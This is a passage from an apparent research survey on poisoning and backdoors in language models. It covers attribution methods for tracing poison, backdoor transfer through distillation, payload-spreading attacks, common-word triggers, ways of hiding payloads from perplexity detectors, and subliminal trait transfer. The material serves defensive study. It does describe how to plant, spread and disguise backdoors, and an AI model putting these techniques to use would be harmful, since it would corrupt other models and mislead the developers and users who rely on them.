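The obvious way to find out what a sample does is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for a whole dataset would take one training run per sample. Influence functions estimate the results from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a formula for the score of a training sample z, which in slightly simpler notation is:

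influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The query q consists of a prompt and the output that the defender wants to explain, such as a recommendation of Citroen. The loss L is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the training sample z changes with each model weight, and ∇L(q) does the same for the query. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A positive score means training on z made the bad output more likely. In a dataset of n samples, removing z should raise the loss on that output by about the score divided by n.

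Suppose a model has only two weights, and the query's gradient is (2, 1), sample A's is (1, 0) and sample B's is (0, 1). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Now suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, because much of the other data depends on the first weight. H⁻¹ divides that part of the score by 4, so A falls to 0.5 while B stays at 1 and becomes the more influential sample. A matters less because the rest of the training data would keep the first weight near its current value even without A.

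The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails for neural networks. Inverting H is also impractical for a large language model, so working methods approximate the inverse or leave it out and compare gradients.

Both gradients come from the trained model, so the developer has to train on the poison before scoring it. The defender also needs a query, which for a backdoor means at least one prompt that triggers it. Attribution is therefore mainly a way to trace a known problem to its source. To use it as a filter before training, a defender has to guess the unwanted behaviour and take the gradients from another model.

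### Ranking known poison

To test attribution, researchers plant poison, produce the bad behaviour and check whether the planted samples come out at the top of the ranking. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, did this with a method called representation gradient tracing. It replaces the gradient over billions of weights with a much shorter description of each sample, which has two parts:

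- the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which indicates how the representation would have to change to begin that response

The influence score is the cosine similarity between a training sample's description and the bad output's description. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The method does not use H.

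The backdoor test used 5,000 instruction samples, 250 of which were poisoned by adding a trigger to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples in each ranking's top 250. A random ranking would average 5%. LESS, a competing method, uses the cosine similarity between weight gradients.

| Model | Representation gradient tracing | LESS | Classical influence function |
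|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.8% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.7% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Li and colleagues attribute the other methods' poor results to the close resemblance between clean and poisoned samples. In another test, they planted 100 factual errors, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, among 1,000 samples. Planted errors made up 88% to 98% of representation gradient tracing's top 100 samples, compared with 28% to 43% of the classical method's. On a set of harmful samples with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, representation gradient tracing took 22 minutes, while the classical method took 20 hours.

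The backdoor suits this method, though, because all the poisoned and test prompts contained the same trigger and their responses had the same slant. A similarity score could match them without tracking cause and effect.

Planted opinions in varied contexts seem harder to find. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 instruction samples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 samples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Influence scores often change from one training run to the next, so their method compares the full distribution of gradient similarities recorded during training with and without a given sample, rather than just the average. It placed just over 60% of the poison in the top 20% of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. But that top fifth contained about 210 samples, of which only around one in seven was poison. A defender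 who read them all would still have missed nearly 40% of the poison.

Fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of such answers with those of 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 matching samples of secure code. They report the AUROC for telling the two kinds of code apart, rather than precision. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and the results were 0.865 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.604 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 47% of the insecure code with the Mistral model and 10% with the Qwen model.

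When the team took the gradients from the same two models before the insecure fine-tuning, the AUROC fell to 0.431 and 0.552. The connection was much clearer in models that had already learned the behaviour, so the method would have given a defender very little help in filtering this code before fine-tuning.

### Removing the samples that score highest

A high influence score should mean that removing the sample will weaken the behaviour, but experiments often fail to confirm this. One difficulty is that retraining a model with a different random seed can change its outputs more than removing one sample does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a test on a small network in which the predicted and actual effects of removing single samples had a correlation close to 0. The researchers found a relationship only after averaging over a very large number of runs. Such checks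 take a lot of compute even for small language models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of 50 removals on GPT-2 small that took 2,550 training runs: 50 with all the data and 50 for each removed sample.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups of samples. They ranked fine-tuning data for four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters by its influence on how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They then took the 2.5% of samples at either end of the ranking and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

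They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B and the HarmBench benchmark, where a higher score means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the samples that supposedly strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.825, as did deleting those that supposedly weakened it. Deleting random samples lowered it to 0.806.

The rankings had still identified samples that mattered. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts that supposedly strengthened refusal but rewrote the responses to discourage it, the score dropped to 0.416. Rewriting random samples in the same way lowered it only to 0.631. Removing some samples probably had little effect because many others also taught the model to refuse.

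Sindlinger and colleagues checked the content of top-ranked samples. They trained models with and without every training sentence that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. This confirmed which sentences had taught the model the pattern or fact, so they could test whether influence scores identified the same sentences. In GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. A defender who deleted the top-ranked sentences might remove related clean text and leave some poison behind.

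Attribution can still be useful when a defender can accept losing a lot of data. As an alternative to their LLM judge, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers from another dataset. They computed the gradients with a small ready-made model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and processed all 939,343 samples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. The automated attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen 3 1.7B and from 38% to 30% for Llama 3.2 1B. A defender can use this filter before observing any misbehaviour, given examples of the behaviour to avoid. However, it discarded about 188,000 samples and left most of the problem in place. Removing 40% of the data brought the Llama model's rate back up to 39%.

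### Behaviour that comes from many samples

Repetition can make attribution harder even when every poisoned sample states the payload in full. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. The influence method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. With EK-FAC, which approximates H more closely, recovery fell from 70% to 45%. A model that rewrites one false claim many times would create a similar situation.

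Gradient-based tracing can miss poisoned samples partly because a sample's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. With the usual loss, the gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Other things being equal, the gradient at p = 0.99 is fifty times smaller than at p = 0.5, so a thoroughly learned payload produces only a weak signal. Averaging over a whole document weakens the signal further, because only a few tokens state the payload. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

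Those corrections should help with reworded copies of a false claim, because each copy still has a few tokens that express it. A trait spread thinly over thousands of harmless answers might have no such tokens. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy, where removing samples has a measurable effect only if the whole group is removed. Attribution would still score and rank every sample, but the order would be mostly noise.

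Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 answers from a clean teacher and 5,000 from a biased one, and the biased answers score one tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. About 55% of the 500 highest-ranked answers would come from the biased teacher, barely more than the 50% in a random selection. Deleting all 500 would leave more than 4,700 biased answers.

However, the difference between the two teachers' average scores would be about five times its standard error, so a defender would see it clearly, but only if they knew which teacher wrote each answer. If one biased teacher wrote the whole dataset, as in the main datasets of Draganov and colleagues, deleting the highest-ranked answers would only leave a smaller dataset by the same teacher.

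## Payloads and backdoors passed on through a model's output

Ordinary payloads rarely appear in a poisoned teacher model's answers, mostly because developers ask it about other subjects. But attackers can design payloads that appear far more often. Some backdoors also reach the student model through the teacher's token probabilities, leaving nothing in the text for a filter to find.

### How unrelated questions dilute a payload

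Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on data with 2% poison, then had it answer other questions from the same public datasets. They used three payloads: a hostile opinion of Donald Trump, a false value of 3.14 for the mathematical constant e, and the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. When they planted these as ordinary question-answer pairs, the infection rates were 0.20%, 0.22% and 0.06%. Five standard backdoor methods gave rates of 0.45% or less. Yet the model had learned the false value of e, with an attack success rate of 100%.

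To find out why so little came through, the team examined about 4.3 million questions from three public datasets. At most 0.24% of the questions in any dataset touched on a poisoned topic. The effect on the infection rate follows from a simple formula:

infection rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the share of questions about the poisoned topic, s is how often the teacher gives the payload in reply to them, and r is how often it gives the payload in reply to anything else. Ordinary poison raises s but leaves r close to zero. If q is 0.09%, one of the shares that Liang and colleagues measured, then 90 of every 100,000 questions are about the poisoned topic. With s at 70% and r at zero, the teacher produces 63 poisoned answers, an infection rate of 0.063%. Adding more poison to the teacher's data can raise s to at most 100%, so with r at zero the attacker gets at most 90 poisoned answers.

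In practice, r is slightly above zero. When the team planted the false value of e as plain text instead of as questions and answers, the infection rate reached 1.1%. The relevant questions alone could not account for that rate, so the model must sometimes have produced the payload without being asked about it.

Dilution also protects the student less than these percentages suggest, because the number of poisoned answers grows with the dataset even if their share stays low. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share. A million questions would give the teacher 900 chances to produce a poisoned answer, and all 900 answers would concern the one subject on which the attacker wants to influence the student.

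Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's answers, and found that the success of ordinary attacks dropped sharply after the first model. But their training sets had only 4,000 or 5,000 samples. If 0.09% of questions are about the topic, a set of 5,000 includes only four or five of them. The result is therefore weak evidence for what would happen with a dataset that has hundreds of relevant answers.

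Backdoors are harder to pass on, because the teacher shows the attacker's behaviour only if a question contains the trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, a million ordinary questions may not include it. De Muri, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), using six existing backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The teachers were backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B, each student started as a clean copy of the same model, and the questions came from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Every student's attack success rate stayed below 6%.

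Five of those six teachers had weak backdoors that worked only 10% to 37% of the time, so their students had little to pick up. The sixth comparison is more convincing because the teacher's backdoor worked 93.3% of the time and its student's only 2.0%.

### When the questions match the poison

The outcome changes if the student's developer happens to query the teacher on the task the attacker poisoned. In one experiment from *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, the researchers put 25 poisoned samples into the 10,000 used to instruction-tune the teacher, Gemma2-9B. Each poisoned sample summarised a product review and included an advertisement for Gibble, a fictional brand. The researchers then trained a smaller student, Gemma2-2B, on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions, 500 from each of ten tasks, including review summarisation.

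The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries, and the student did so in 76.9%. Neither model advertised it on other tasks. In this experiment q was 10%, so roughly 350 of the student's 5,000 training answers would have contained the advertisement. That q is over a hundred times the 0.09% in the earlier calculation.

In a second version, the researchers spread 50 poisoned samples across the kinds of task the student would learn. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers on those tasks, but in only 5.6% on 50 tasks that neither model had seen in training. The student did so in 73.6% and 33.4% of its answers, respectively. Because it had trained mostly on answers containing advertisements, the student learned to advertise across a wider range of tasks than its teacher did.

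Both versions assume that the attacker can get questions similar to those the student's developer will use, though not the exact ones. This is plausible when developers rely on well-known public datasets, but less so when a company collects private questions from its users.

None of the perplexity filters, bias detectors or LLM judges was an adequate defence in these tests. A made-up brand name should still be fairly easy to find with word counts, since "Gibble" would appear in about 7% of the teacher's answers and in almost no reference text. An attacker promoting a real brand would be harder to catch this way, because a defender would expect real brands in product reviews.

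### Payloads planted in unrelated answers

The attacker can also avoid the need for matching questions by raising r. Liang and colleagues' Virus Infection Attack places the payload inside otherwise normal answers on many subjects, so the model learns to mention it whatever the question. For example, one poisoned training sample was a travel itinerary for Africa that included a remark about Trump.

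With 2% of the teacher's data poisoned, the most infectious variants put the claim about OpenAI into 87.8% of the teacher's answers, the remark about Trump into 85.6%, and the false value of e into 62.4%. Poison was therefore up to 44 times as common in the answers as in the teacher's training data. The attack also remained effective across the five generations of models, whereas the ordinary versions faded.

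The same approach raised the infection rates of the five backdoor methods from below 0.5% to between 22% and 67%. However, it turned each backdoor into ordinary text describing the request and the attacker's preferred response, so a filter on the teacher's answers could have examined both. It also made the backdoors less reliable in the teacher. For one method, success on triggered prompts fell from 100% to 18.5%. With a mix of ordinary and spreading poison, success on triggered prompts recovered in most cases and infection rates stayed high.

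These rates somewhat overstate the harm, because they count every answer that contains the payload's wording. In one infected answer, the model gave the false value of e and immediately added that 3.14 is actually the value of π. In others, it followed the remark about Trump with a call to respect different opinions.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The team planted the poison during fine-tuning, where 2% of 5,000 samples is only 100. The same share of a million samples would be 20,000. The teacher's new questions came from different parts of the same datasets as its training questions, so the experiments don't show how well a payload would spread if the second developer asked very different kinds of question.

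### The price of concealment

Liang and colleagues tested whether a perplexity detector could find payloads that are out of place in the surrounding text, such as a remark about Trump in the middle of an African itinerary. Their detector averages perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and flags a sample if any average exceeds a threshold. A short payload is therefore not hidden by averaging over a long document.

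When the payload was at a random point in the answer, the detector caught 87.2% of the poisoned samples, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. Choosing the position more carefully reduced the share caught to 45.6%. When a language model also wrote linking text to make the payload fit its surroundings, the detector caught only 29.2%. Averaging over seven tokens instead of three lowered the false-positive rate to 4.8%, but it also lowered the true-positive rate from 40.8% to 11.6%.

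The team used equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples in this test. In a training set of 5,000 samples with 2% poison, the three-token detector would flag about 670 of the 4,900 clean samples. It would catch 87 of the 100 poisoned samples if the payloads were at random points, but only 29 if the attacker had disguised them.

The disguise had a drawback for the attacker, though. The table compares infection rates for ordinary poison, payloads in quotation marks inserted into unrelated answers, and payloads with linking text.

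| Payload | Ordinary poison | Inserted in quotation marks | Inserted with linking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of Donald Trump | 0.20% | 57.9% | 23.0% |
| False value of e | 0.22% | 57.5% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI as the best company | 0.06% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

For the first two payloads, the linking text reduced the infection rate by 60% and 75%. It made almost no difference to the third, so attackers do not always have to choose between hiding a payload and spreading it. Even the lowest rate, 14.5%, was seven times the share of poison in the teacher's training data. Part of the reduction could also come from the team's use of an exact search to count infections, which would miss some copies if the linking text led the model to reword the payload.

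Placing the payload carefully rather than at random raised the infection rate for the opinion of Trump from 65% to 72%, lowered it for the false value of e from 40% to 29%, and left it at about 66% for OpenAI. Careful placement also accounted for most of the fall in the detector's true-positive rate. Adding the linking text reduced the true-positive rate further, but by a smaller amount, and it lowered the infection rate more than placement did in two of the three tasks. The linking text also made the teacher more likely to repeat two of the payloads when asked directly. For the opinion of Trump, the success rate of direct questions rose from 46% to 78%.

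These detection results are all for the poison in the teacher's training data. The second developer has only the teacher's answers, and Liang and colleagues did not run the detector on those. If that developer scored the answers with the poisoned teacher itself, the payload would probably have low perplexity, because the teacher generated it. Perplexity might be higher under a different model, because the payload changes the subject suddenly. An LLM judge might also flag it, since a remark about Trump in an email to an estate agent is much easier to spot than the Gibble advertisements, which at least concerned shopping.

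### Searching for repeated sentences

Spreading a payload widely also creates repetition. Each of Liang and colleagues' attacks used only three fixed sentences. At an infection rate of 14.5%, 5,000 answers would contain about 725 copies, or roughly 240 of each sentence. The same remark about Trump appearing in answers about travel, gardening and fiction would be very odd in clean data.

A defender could split all the answers into sentences, count exact repeats, and list those that occur in answers to unrelated questions. This proposal is inferred from the published payloads, and none of the experiments described here included such a filter. It would not require a clean teacher or any prior suspicion about Trump or OpenAI, and it would work better as the infection rate rises.

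The list of repeated sentences would include many harmless ones, because language models often reuse stock openings, apologies and phrases such as "let's solve this step by step". But a person could review a few hundred repeated sentences, even if the dataset had a million answers. Stock phrases also tend to suit any subject, so a claim about a politician or a company would be easier to spot among them.

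Rewording is a bigger problem for this method. An attacker could word the same claim in many ways, and the teacher or student might also paraphrase it. The defender would then have to group sentences by meaning, which produces more false matches. A varied payload might spread less well than a fixed sentence, but the experiments did not test that. Checking for repetition would also help little against ordinary poison. At an infection rate of 0.2%, 5,000 answers would contain only ten copies, most of them probably in answers to relevant questions.

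### Triggers made of common words

A rare trigger fails to transfer because it hardly ever occurs in the student's training questions. To avoid this problem, De Muri and colleagues designed a backdoor called T-MTB, whose trigger is a set of words that are each common but rarely appear together. The teacher shows the full behaviour only when all of them are present, so its answers to ordinary questions look normal.

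The method relies on distillation from token probabilities (logit distillation) rather than from written answers alone (sequence distillation). Suppose the attacker wants the model to switch to French, and one of the trigger words raises the chance that an answer begins in French from 0.01% to 1%. If a filter checks 100 written answers to questions with that word, on average about one will begin in French. In logit distillation, the higher probability affects the student's training on all 100. The student can gradually learn to associate each trigger word with French, and the effects combine when all the words appear.

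The researchers checked this explanation by removing every Alpaca sample that contained a trigger word, then gradually putting the samples back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more samples. Most of the effect came from samples that contained exactly one trigger word, probably because these were by far the most common. A filter that searches the answers for the attacker's behaviour would have little to remove, because the samples that carry the backdoor have ordinary questions and replies.

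In their main experiments, De Muri and colleagues distilled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The highest attack success rates were about 60%, but results varied widely between datasets. For harmful requests, a trigger based on Alpaca alone succeeded 23.9% of the time in one test on a student trained on Alpaca, while a larger set of triggers based on three datasets reached 59.9% in a student trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

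Some of the students also became less safe without the trigger. In a test with Qwen2.5, the student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45.3% when it was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed a problem. When Llama 2 was the teacher and Mistral 7B the student, the rates were 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so the backdoor had not transferred.

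The results for switching to French were much clearer. The Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Mistral students answered in French between 49.7% and 68.6% of the time with the trigger, and at most 3.3% of the time without it.

This attack assumes the attacker can anticipate which dataset the student's developer will use, although an exact match was not always necessary. For harmful requests, the backdoor transferred in almost every combination of anticipated and actual dataset, which the researchers attribute to English words that all the datasets share. For French, triggers chosen from a mathematics dataset did not transfer well to other subjects. The attacker also needs to control the teacher's fine-tuning and persuade someone else to use the resulting model, which most people who can post text on the web could not do.

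### Written answers compared with token probabilities

If the signal is in the probabilities, a student that trains only on text should be much safer. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms of distillation in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They taught Qwen3 and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. The students had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and none of their training samples demonstrated the backdoor.

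Across four triggers and two kinds of training data, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Students trained on token probabilities refused 20.5%. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a Gemma student with a T-MTB trigger and questions from Dolly. Sequence distillation with the same student, trigger and questions gave 1.5%.

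The team ran most of these configurations only once, but the difference between the two methods is large and appears in both model families. The difference does not extend to every kind of poison, because Draganov and colleagues found that a trait can pass to a student model through text that never mentions it.

Some of the rare triggers also transferred through logit distillation, with refusal rates of up to 46% on the Dolly questions. De Muri and colleagues also used logit distillation, but their strongest standard backdoor almost vanished. The models, questions and target behaviours all differed, so it is unclear which explains the discrepancy. A backdoor with a rare trigger can therefore still pass to a student that has access to the teacher's probabilities.

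The experiment also shows that searching for the exact payload can fail. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, but the students refused in different words. A search for the original sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every student, even the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests. The team found the refusals with an LLM judge, which agreed with people on 98% of a sample of 50 responses.

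Generated text transmits a backdoor much more effectively when the questions contain the trigger. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B as both teacher and student and put a trigger in 2% of the questions. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Sequence distillation gave the student an attack success rate of 56.7%, compared with 61.7% for logit distillation. The standard deviations were 10.4 and 7.6 percentage points, so the two methods may not differ here.

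These results are consistent if the teacher's written answers carry a backdoor only when they demonstrate it. When a question contains the trigger, the teacher writes the attacker's preferred answer, which creates an ordinary poisoned sample. A filter can check that sample in the usual ways, by looking for the unusual string in the question or the harmful content in the answer, but the text contains neither if no question includes the trigger.

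### Students that write their own answers

In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. The student then adjusts its own probabilities to be closer to the teacher's. The training set consists only of questions, so there are no teacher answers to filter.

This method had an attack success rate of 89.2% in Fu and colleagues' comparison, against 56.7% for sequence distillation. They also tested students of 1 to 8 billion parameters and teachers of up to 32 billion. With the trigger in only 0.5% of the questions, the attack still succeeded 31.7% to 71.7% of the time.

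The researchers then removed every harmful answer from the student before the teacher could evaluate it. Attack success still rose as they added more triggered questions, much as it had without the filter, because the student was learning from the teacher's probabilities even when its own answers were harmless.

In another test, the student received the average of the teacher's log probabilities for each question with and without the trigger. Averaging removed nearly all the difference between the student's behaviour on triggered and normal questions. This confirms that the difference in the teacher's probabilities carries the backdoor, but a defender would have to know the trigger to use averaging.

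Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, obtained more mixed results with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They added triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 3%, attack success was about 67% when the teacher and student both had 3 billion parameters and 50% when both had 7 billion. When the teacher was larger than the student, success was close to zero at poisoning rates of 1% and 3%, but at 10% it was 98% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 52% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

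The low rates were partly due to short training. When Luo and colleagues trained for 16 passes through the data, the smallest student's success rate at 3% poison rose from near zero to 81%. With ten triggered prompts, the success rate for the pair of 3-billion-parameter models rose from near zero after 8 passes to 67% after 16. The student also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

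The team also tried limiting how strongly the teacher's feedback could change the student, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. This delayed the backdoor in several settings, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the limit does not reliably prevent transfer as training continues. The survey adds that the attack needs both a compromised teacher and poisoned prompts, so the results are not evidence that backdoors arise during distillation from a clean teacher.

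### Separating the teacher from the triggered prompts

If the training questions already include the trigger, the student might learn the backdoor from those samples rather than from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?* with three pairs of models, each with a teacher of 3 or 4 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 or 1 billion. The trigger was a rare two-letter string meant to produce a fixed refusal.

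Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which had the trigger. Some students learned from both the teacher's text and its token probabilities. Others had no teacher and trained on human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The researchers measured selectivity, the refusal rate with the real trigger minus the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings. A score of 1 means the model always refuses with the trigger and never with the other strings.

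| Student | Trigger position | Selectivity without a teacher | Selectivity with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | End of prompt | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 1B | End of prompt | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | End of prompt | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Random | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Random | −0.01 | −0.03 |

When the trigger was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned samples almost as well without a teacher as with one. A high attack success rate after distillation would therefore be little evidence that the teacher had passed the backdoor on to these students. The teacher mattered more when the trigger appeared at random positions, which seems to be harder for a small model to learn from 150 samples.

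The Qwen student needed a teacher even when the trigger was at the end. Sumit and colleagues trained another version on the teacher's text alone, without its probabilities, to separate their effects. Its selectivity was 0.40, so the text accounted for about three quarters of the teacher's contribution. This version refused 62% of prompts with the trigger, compared with about 10% without a teacher and 95% with both text and probabilities.

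The extra effect of the teacher's text came from the 2,850 clean answers, because the triggered samples had the same refusal with or without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds the teacher's writing easier to learn than human writing, which leaves more of its capacity for the few poisoned samples. The students' average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on human answers, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. If they are right, clean text from a model could help a student learn poison from elsewhere in the dataset.

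The training prompts also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers that had learned a trigger at the end of a prompt still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it was in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when the trigger was at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. A defender who tested only the middle position could wrongly conclude that the student had lost the backdoor.

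When Sumit and colleagues removed all the triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every model family. Filtering prompts is therefore promising against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The prompts may still be in the attacker's original words even if a teacher wrote every answer, so a search for unusual strings is more likely to find the trigger there than in the answers. This search would not stop a trigger made of common words, for which sequence distillation without token probabilities has worked better so far.

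## Traits passed on through text that does not mention them

Student models trained on a teacher model's written answers rarely picked up a backdoor unless the questions contained its trigger. Traits can pass through text more easily. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how a student trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher that favours owls may come to favour owls too, although no list mentions an animal.

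### The number-sequence experiment

Researchers tell an ordinary chat model, the teacher, that it loves owls. They do this in the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. They then show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the list. They discard any reply that isn't just numbers in the requested format and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never receives the system prompt. To measure the effect, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

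*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* repeats the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and 25,800 lists from a teacher that prefers cats. When the researchers trained all the student's weights, it named cats 3% of the time. When they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, it named cats 87% of the time. The addition had rank 1, which limits the change to one independent direction. The researchers reported each set-up at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

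Training all the weights does not prevent the effect if there is enough data. With 10,000 lists, only students with low-rank additions clearly acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students acquired it at every rank tested, and so did a student whose weights were all trainable. Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. After 40 passes through the same 10,000 lists, high-rank students still showed a weaker preference for cats than students trained twice on 25,800 different lists.

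These results correct an earlier conclusion. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at middle ranks and vanished when all the weights were trainable. But they used the same learning rate for every rank, and the peak disappeared when the later team tuned it for each rank.

The student model's preference often appears only under the system prompt used in training. One student, trained under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested this student only with the default prompt would have seen little sign of the preference.

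A failure to reproduce the effect is weak evidence that a model is immune. Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1 using 10,000 lists per dataset. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used 30,000 and reached almost 100% preference for the target animal in Llama 3.1 8B.

Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect when the training text was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a preference for an animal. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) produced it with seven more kinds of task in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

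### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any input moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it its trait. For a given input, the matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.

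If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. If Δ was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also makes the trait more likely.

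Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's change is (2, 1). The trait depends on the first weight, while the output on number lists depends mostly on the second, with gradient J = (0.1, 1). The teacher's and student's outputs differ by 1.2, so the student moves in the direction (0.12, 1.2). Its first weight moves towards the teacher's, but only slightly. If J were (0, 1), the student would still move towards the teacher overall, but its first weight would not change and it would not acquire the trait.

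The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It covers only a small change in the teacher and a single small step by the student, and it does not apply when the two start from different weights. It also does not fit the standard number experiment very well, because the teacher's preference there comes from a system prompt, which leaves its weights identical to the student's and makes Δ zero. The theorem fits better when the teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning, which Cloud and colleagues also tested.

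*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines whether the argument holds over many training steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits through the ten outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

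The student learned to recognize digits because its training steps overlapped slightly but consistently with steps that would have improved this skill. The cosine similarity between them averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

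Other set-ups transfer little or nothing. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared ordinary networks with quantum ones. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in photographs of clothing while still reading digits normally. They trained a student from the same starting point to imitate only the teacher's digit outputs. In ordinary convolutional networks, the student learned essentially none of the confusion. In a very small fully connected network, it made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. In tests with a broader set of outputs, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point.

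Learning from sampled text is also difficult because each list gives only noisy evidence of how the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) models the student's task as working backwards from this evidence to a hidden change in the teacher. Errors that are barely noticeable in a single step can dominate the final result, which helps explain why most demonstrations use tens of thousands of samples.

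### Which tokens carry the signal

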